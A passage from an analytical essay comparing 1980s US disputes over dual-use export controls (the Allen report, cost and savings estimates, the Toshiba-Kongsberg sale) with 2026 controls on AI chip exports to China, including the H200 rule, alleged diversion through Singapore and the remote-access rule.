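The paper also weakened Bucy's case for controlling know-how rather than products. The Pentagon now concluded that protecting dual-use products was just as important, because Soviet engineers copied their designs. Intel's 8080A microprocessor, for example, had a Soviet counterpart with a nearly identical part number. That conclusion made it harder to use the list to relax controls on ordinary products, as Congress had intended.

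A National Academies panel chaired by Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, made the most careful outside assessment. The main chapter on the evidence in its 1987 report, usually called the Allen report, is *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*. By the Soviet Union's own count, some 70 per cent of the Western items it sought and obtained were under security controls. The share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when controls were looser. But Soviet collectors met only about a third of their requirements each year and paid at least twice the market price for illegal purchases. The panel inferred that controls raised costs and caused delays but rarely stopped a determined effort. Nobody knew how much the delays had held up actual weapons.

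### The Pentagon's savings estimate

A 1985 study for the Pentagon tried to estimate the value of the controls. Its analysts started with about 2,000 licence applications from 1983 and 1984, mainly rejected ones for direct exports to the Soviet bloc. Military and technical experts picked out 79 that involved important, up-to-date technology which Soviet engineers could copy. They then estimated that the Soviet Union would have saved $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years if it had received and used these items, and that the United States and its allies would have had to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to counter the resulting Soviet improvement.

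The National Academies panel found that the analysts had not asked whether the Soviet Union could get the same items elsewhere or had already done so. The analysts had also assumed that Soviet industry could make full use of everything it received, and that refusing a licence kept the technology out for good. The panel requested the supporting data but did not get it. It also found no support in the study for the larger claim that the whole Soviet programme cost the West $20 billion to $50 billion a year. Lichenstein and other supporters of controls repeated that figure.

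Another reason to doubt the Pentagon's estimate is that it makes the average refused sale worth more to the Soviet Union than the F-18 radar documents. Spread over 79 applications, the estimated savings come to between $84 million and $168 million each. Soviet figures put research savings from the commission's programme at 1.4 billion roubles for 1976–80, or about $2.2 billion at the rate the Pentagon's paper used. That is roughly $450 million a year from thousands of acquisitions, against the Pentagon's $500 million to $1 billion a year from 79 refused licences. The comparison is rough, since the Soviet figures covered research and left out capital costs, but it suggests that the Pentagon's estimate was high.

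Even a correct estimate would have been of little use to Congress in understanding the dispute between the departments, because nearly all the applications were for direct sales to the Soviet bloc, which Commerce accepted the Pentagon's right to review. The study did not measure what the Pentagon prevented by checking sales to Austria or Singapore.

### What the controls cost

The government knew little about the trade it was regulating. Commerce did not record how much of the licensed value exporters actually shipped, and its control categories did not match those in the export statistics. In 1985 it approved individual licences for $26.1 billion of "electronic computing equipment", although the country exported only $15 billion of computers. The gap arose partly because the category also included other products containing microprocessors. The Allen panel's consultants estimated that $62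 billion of exports went out under the two main kinds of validated licence that year, about 40 per cent of American manufactured exports.

William Finan, an economic consultant, then estimated what the controls cost. His total was $9.3 billion for 1985:

- $5.9 billion in lost sales to non-communist countries;
- $1.4 billion in lost sales to the Soviet bloc;
- $0.5 billion each for paperwork, reduced research spending, refused licences and lost profits.

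In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, Finan based the largest item on a small natural experiment and used that as the basis for the rest. In April 1984 Commerce removed the licence requirement from about half the categories of analytic instruments, such as laboratory equipment containing microprocessors. Eight months later it restored the requirement for many of them. After allowing for exchange rates, prices and foreign demand, the consultants found that exports were about 7 per cent above their expected level during the relaxation and later fell 12 per cent below it.

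Finan took 10 per cent as the typical loss and applied it to exports sent to CoCom countries under individual licences. For other destinations he adjusted the rate using his own scores for how badly controls affected each market. He assumed half the rate for distribution licences and a tenth for related goods that needed no application. The analytic instruments result was evidence that licensing could drive away customers, but extending it to aircraft and computers required a good deal of judgement. Finan called his estimate an order of magnitude. He thought it too low, because it left out small firms that never tried to export and long-term damage to customer relationships.

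The estimate may also be too high, because it includes lost profits and research spending that would partly have come out of the sales already counted. The Congressional Research Service (2000) later raised a more basic objection. When exports fall, an economy loses the gain from trade, which is usually only a fraction of the value of the sales, since workers and materials can go to other uses. The same objection applies to Finan's figure of 188,000 lost jobs, which he calculated directly from the value of lost exports.

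The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported that Perle denounced the Allen report and its authors. It also reported the full $9.3 billion as lost sales, although Finan's figure for lost sales was $7.3 billion. The panel had published the estimate as a "frame of reference" and said its own recommendations did not depend on it.

Finan's estimated loss of $9.3 billion a year and the Pentagon's estimated savings of up to $1 billion a year measured different things, so comparing them does not show whether the controls were worth their cost. The Pentagon's analysts estimated what the Soviet Union would gain if Washington granted licences it had refused. Finan compared the existing system with one in which every CoCom country applied the same rules, so he measured the cost of being stricter than the allies. A common CoCom system could have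 gone on refusing all 79 of the Pentagon's important cases while removing most of the loss that Finan counted. Both figures could therefore be right, and a government that accepted both would still have had good reason to keep some controls and drop others.

Finan estimated that 94 per cent of licensed trade was in goods below the highest level of military importance, and that these goods accounted for most of the lost business. The Pentagon's experts found only 79 of 2,000 cases important. This evidence suggests that a short list of closely guarded items would have kept much of the benefit of export controls at far less cost, as Bucy had hoped in 1976.

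### What buyers could get elsewhere

The effect of an export control also depends on foreign availability. The Allen panel described an American company that applied in March 1983 to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument needed a licence because of its processors and disk drives, components that factories in several countries made by the million. The US government took 910 days to approve the sale. In the meantime, a German competitor sold several similar systems to customers in the bloc. German and Japanese firms already held two-thirds of the world market.

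The panel also surveyed 170 exporters. Just over half said they had lost sales in the past year, mainly because of export controls, and 38 per cent had customers who said they would prefer a supplier outside the United States. Companies have an interest in blaming the government for lost orders, and customers seldom have a single reason for choosing another supplier. The analytic instruments case is better evidence because sales changed when the rules changed.

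Not every American product had a foreign substitute. Finan assumed that the most advanced goods had few, so he attributed most of the losses to less advanced ones. But officials did not sort goods this way. A third of the licence applications the panel sampled for non-communist countries were for items that CoCom members could sell even to the Soviet bloc without asking one another. The Pentagon had compiled the MCTL, by then 800 pages long, without considering foreign availability or whether anyone could enforce a control.

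### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The Allen report appeared in January 1987, when Congress was considering looser controls. Within months a scandal had weakened support for loosening them. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, had shipped large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard in the early 1980s. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, had supplied their computer controls. The machines could cut propellers to very precise shapes, which helps make submarines quieter. CoCom banned such sales, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model.

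Pentagon officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines much harder to detect, and some members of Congress put the cost of restoring the American lead at $30 billion. The machines may well have helped, but probably not as much as these claims implied. Soviet submarines began getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow until 1985, had told the Soviet navy how easily the United States could track its submarines. Quieter engines and better mountings mattered as well as propellers. Norwegian police later found that firms in several other Western countries had also sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools, some of them in the 1970s.

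Congress gave these doubts less weight than the image of allied companies arming the Soviet navy. Members smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the 1988 trade act banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Supporters of looser controls lost much of their momentum.

Stricter American licensing would almost certainly not have stopped the sale. A Japanese company sold the machines with Norwegian controls, and no exporter had to apply to Commerce, so the Pentagon would have had no application to review. Adding the machines to the MCTL would have changed nothing, because CoCom had already banned them. The United States claimed authority over foreign products containing American parts or technology, but the Allen panel found that independent foreign firms submitted only about 10 per cent of applications under those rules. Most CoCom governments refused to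 help enforce the rules.

The case did support Bryen's complaint that Norway and Japan had too few officials to police their exports. It was up to those two governments to fix this, since their officials could have inspected the machines before they left. After the scandal, under heavy American pressure, Japan lengthened prison sentences for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff.

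## What the precedent says about AI chip exports

The 1988 trade act left open whether the Pentagon could review exports to countries outside the communist bloc. President Clinton settled the question in December 1995 with Executive Order 12981, which let the Departments of Defense, State and Energy review any licence application Commerce received, whatever the destination. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and CoCom had dissolved. The 1979 Act lapsed for the last time in 2001. Presidents used emergency powers to keep its controls in force until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date.

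### Who decides on a licence now

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for dual-use exports and issues the licences. It has nine days to decide an application, return it, ask for more information or refer it to the other departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020). A department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Under the 1995 order, if the departments disagree, an interagency committee discusses the case and its chairman, a Commerce official, decides. A dissenting department can then appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, a cabinet-level board and finally the President. The process, including appeals, is supposed to take at most 90 days.

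The departments vote in both the panel and the board, so the others can outvote Commerce. Bryen, who complained in 1985 that Commerce overrode his office's objections, would have welcomed the present procedure. But it covers only licence applications, so it doesn't help when an export needs no licence, or when other departments want a new rule and Commerce does not write one. Both problems arose in 2026.

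### Another search for critical technologies

The 2018 Act also required the President to set up an interagency process for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies", as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains. Officials again had to decide what a broad phrase covered. In November 2018 Commerce asked for public comment on fourteen candidate fields, including biotechnology, robotics, advanced materials and artificial intelligence. Exporters could learn about as much from this list as from the MCTL's seventeen headings in 1980. By 2022 BIS had stopped trying to sort technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" ones.

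AI chips are much easier to define. BIS controls them by measured performance, chiefly a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An exporter can calculate the score to find out whether the control applies. This is closer to the short, exact list that Congress expected in 1979 than anything the Pentagon produced. The departments still quarrelled, because agreeing on which chips mattered would not settle whether to allow their sale.

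### Selling the H200

In 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to China in return for a 25 per cent tariff, according to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, an article for the news site Axios. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. On 15 January 2026 it published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and other chips below set limits. The main conditions were:

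- American customers must not face delays because of the exports;
- shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to users in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave;
- the buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

The first two conditions have little to do with keeping technology from an enemy. They resemble the export controls of the late 1940s, which Congress kept mainly to stop foreign demand from driving up American prices.

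The rule leaves each decision to "BIS and reviewing agencies", so the other departments can object to a sale. It also keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in third countries, so a Chinese firm has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling China less powerful chips helps American security because the sales discourage China from developing its own and keep it dependent on the United States. Caputo and Curi report that he largely convinced both President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bryen had reached the opposite conclusion about the VAX, arguing that refusing to sell it did more damage because Soviet engineers depended on it.

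The two arguments are compatible up to a point, since a country has to sell a product before anyone can depend on it. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to cut off the supply at some stage. Huang's argument is also harder to check than Heinz's argument about foreign availability, because it relies on a forecast of what Chinese chipmakers would achieve without American competition.

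### Three presidential approvals

The later dispute concerned chips that may have reached China without a licence. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

On 11 November 2026 Caputo and Curi reported that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion three times, in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick had repeatedly obstructed it. Their six unnamed sources had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. The sources said that on 5 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why Commerce had not imposed the controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser,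 took Bessent's side.

The group went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". The others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump consulted Elon Musk by phone and told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", and six days later Commerce had still not acted. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

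The officials quoted in the article all sound like Lutnick's opponents. One of them said that Lutnick had earlier met the President privately to change his mind. If Lutnick succeeded, Commerce may have been following the President's latest wishes for part of the year while the other departments relied on an earlier decision. The article also does not say whether the three approvals covered the same measures. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that some former Commerce officials separately alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Their allegation makes the general charge more believable but does not confirm what happened on 5 November.

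An official could favour open sales of H200s and still want to shut down Megaspeed, so the case for selling them does not explain the delay. Smugglers pay no tariff and bypass the laboratory, and their chips may be models that the January rule excludes. Lutnick's reported objection was that China might retaliate. Commerce had much less reason to fear retaliation from the Soviet Union, a far smaller trading partner.

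### A rule from the Treasury

On 16 November, within a week of the article, Commerce filed an interim final rule, which took effect three days later without prior public comment. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

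The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) dealt first with a gap that BIS had left open. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over the internet, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent time on them in another country.

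Exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or a little over 570 chips at the January rule's limit of 21,000 TPP per chip. Data centres that share work across a network count together, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it receives the chips. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

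The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser (Rubio held both posts in November 2026), but the clause gives the Pentagon no role in the decision.

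While tightening this control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left another on hold. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, but that November it suspended the change for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### Singapore and Malaysia again

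Caputo and Curi do not mention the 1980s, so the parallels here are inferences from the documents of the two periods. The clearest parallel is that Singapore and Malaysia were among the fifteen countries in Reagan's 1985 directive and are both in the 2026 rule. In each case officials feared that a lawful buyer in a trading hub would pass the goods to a country that could not buy them directly.

The directive changed who reviewed applications that exporters already had to file, whereas the 2026 rule creates the requirement to apply. Before November, a company could generally ship advanced chips to a Singaporean buyer without a licence, so the Pentagon had no application to review, even though it had the right to review every one. Defense, State and Energy can now examine these sales under the ordinary procedure. Although the rule came from the Treasury, it may therefore expand the Pentagon's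 role more than the directive did.

Officials also face the old problem of unknown customers, because a data centre that rents out its chips is in much the same position as the distributors whose resales worried the Pentagon in 1985. The January rule requires a list of remote users, much as the departments had planned to make some distributors name their customers. The November rule adds checks on who directly or indirectly owns each customer.

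Enforcement has become easier in that a large data centre is difficult to hide and an inspector can count the chips in it. The German dealer who ordered workstations to his apartment left much less to inspect. Enforcement has also become harder, because an inspector cannot tell from a chip count who is using the chips at a given time and depends on the operator's records to find out.

On ownership, the new rule follows the Pentagon's position in the old dispute over Soviet-owned firms such as Transnautic. It classifies a company by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a data centre's customer in Singapore counts as Chinese if its parent is based in China. BIS does not yet apply the same principle to its list of restricted companies, because its rule on affiliates is suspended.

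Commerce's best argument from the 1980s, that Pentagon review delayed thousands of routine sales, is much weaker for AI chips. BIS expected the January rule to bring in only about 100 more applications a year. Because the cases are so few and each is worth so much money, several departments can examine every one, and checking that the buyer exists justifies a few weeks' delay. The November rule will add more applications, but they still concern a narrow class of product from a few suppliers.

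Having few suppliers also changes the politics. Thousands of exporters complained to Congress about lost sales in the 1980s, whereas one chief executive could put his case directly to the President in 2026.

### Renting a computer

Remote access fits badly into the Bucy Report's distinction between products and know-how. A company that rents chips gets even less than a buyer, since it never holds the machine, so by Bucy's reasoning renting out chips should be among the safest kinds of trade.

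Temporary use of AI chips can leave a customer with a lasting capability, which is what Bucy feared from the transfer of know-how. A customer that rents enough chips for long enough can train a model, keep it when the lease ends, copy it, and use it for purposes the data centre's owner never hears about. BIS gives this as its reason for the control, naming cyber-espionage and weapons development among the possible uses.

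BIS was slow to apply its rules to chip rentals. Renting hundreds of advanced chips to a Chinese company did not count as an export until November 2026, even though a conversation with a foreigner could already count as one in 1980.

### Controls without CoCom

The United States no longer has a committee of allies that agrees on a common embargo. Under the November rule, Commerce may instead put pressure on a country that tolerates evasion by restricting imports from it, imposing new licence requirements or downgrading its standing in the export control system.

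CoCom governments were reluctant to enforce American rules in the 1980s, which gives reason to doubt that other governments will readily enforce American controls on AI chips. Malaysia and Singapore have less reason to cooperate than CoCom members did, since they never agreed to the policy and stand to lose data centre business.

Washington does, however, have more leverage over chips than it had over personal computers or spectrometers. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and BIS claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so buyers have fewer other suppliers. How long that lasts depends on the Chinese alternatives that Huang says he wants to forestall. The cases for strict controls and for selling therefore both depend on the same uncertain forecast about those alternatives.

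### After the President decides

Under the 1979 Act and the 1995 order, the President's decision was supposed to end a dispute. In 2026, if the Axios account is right, the other departments had won at the highest level three times but still had no controls, because Commerce had to write and issue them and had not done so.

The Treasury and the National Security Council got round this by writing the rule themselves, which the Pentagon never managed to do with the MCTL. Commerce still keeps a good deal of control over the result, because BIS will process the applications case by case and Lutnick can decide whether to add more countries.

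Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly had already proposed a way to reduce one kind of delay. Their June 2026 bill would speed up decisions on adding foreign companies to Commerce's Entity List, which names those subject to special restrictions, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026).

A more drastic remedy is the separate licensing agency that Senator Garn wanted in 1983. Defense Secretary Robert Gates revived the idea in April 2010, when he proposed one agency to license arms and dual-use goods, one control list, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration concentrated on reconciling the two existing lists and never made a specific proposal for the agency.

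The 2026 dispute only somewhat strengthens the case for such an agency. The under secretary for export controls, a post that dates from the 1985 Act, still answers to the Secretary of Commerce. Caputo and Curi's sources say that both Lutnick and the current under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, resisted the curbs. An independent director would not be responsible for promoting exports, but would still work for a President who had approved both the H200 sales and the crackdown and who, by one official's account, was open to private persuasion.

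The Senate Banking Committee, which considered Garn's bill in 1983, is now investigating. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls. Lutnick agreed to testify on 10 December, then withdrew. After the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him to testify, a White House official said Lutnick would accept a new date, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences from the Commerce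 Department.
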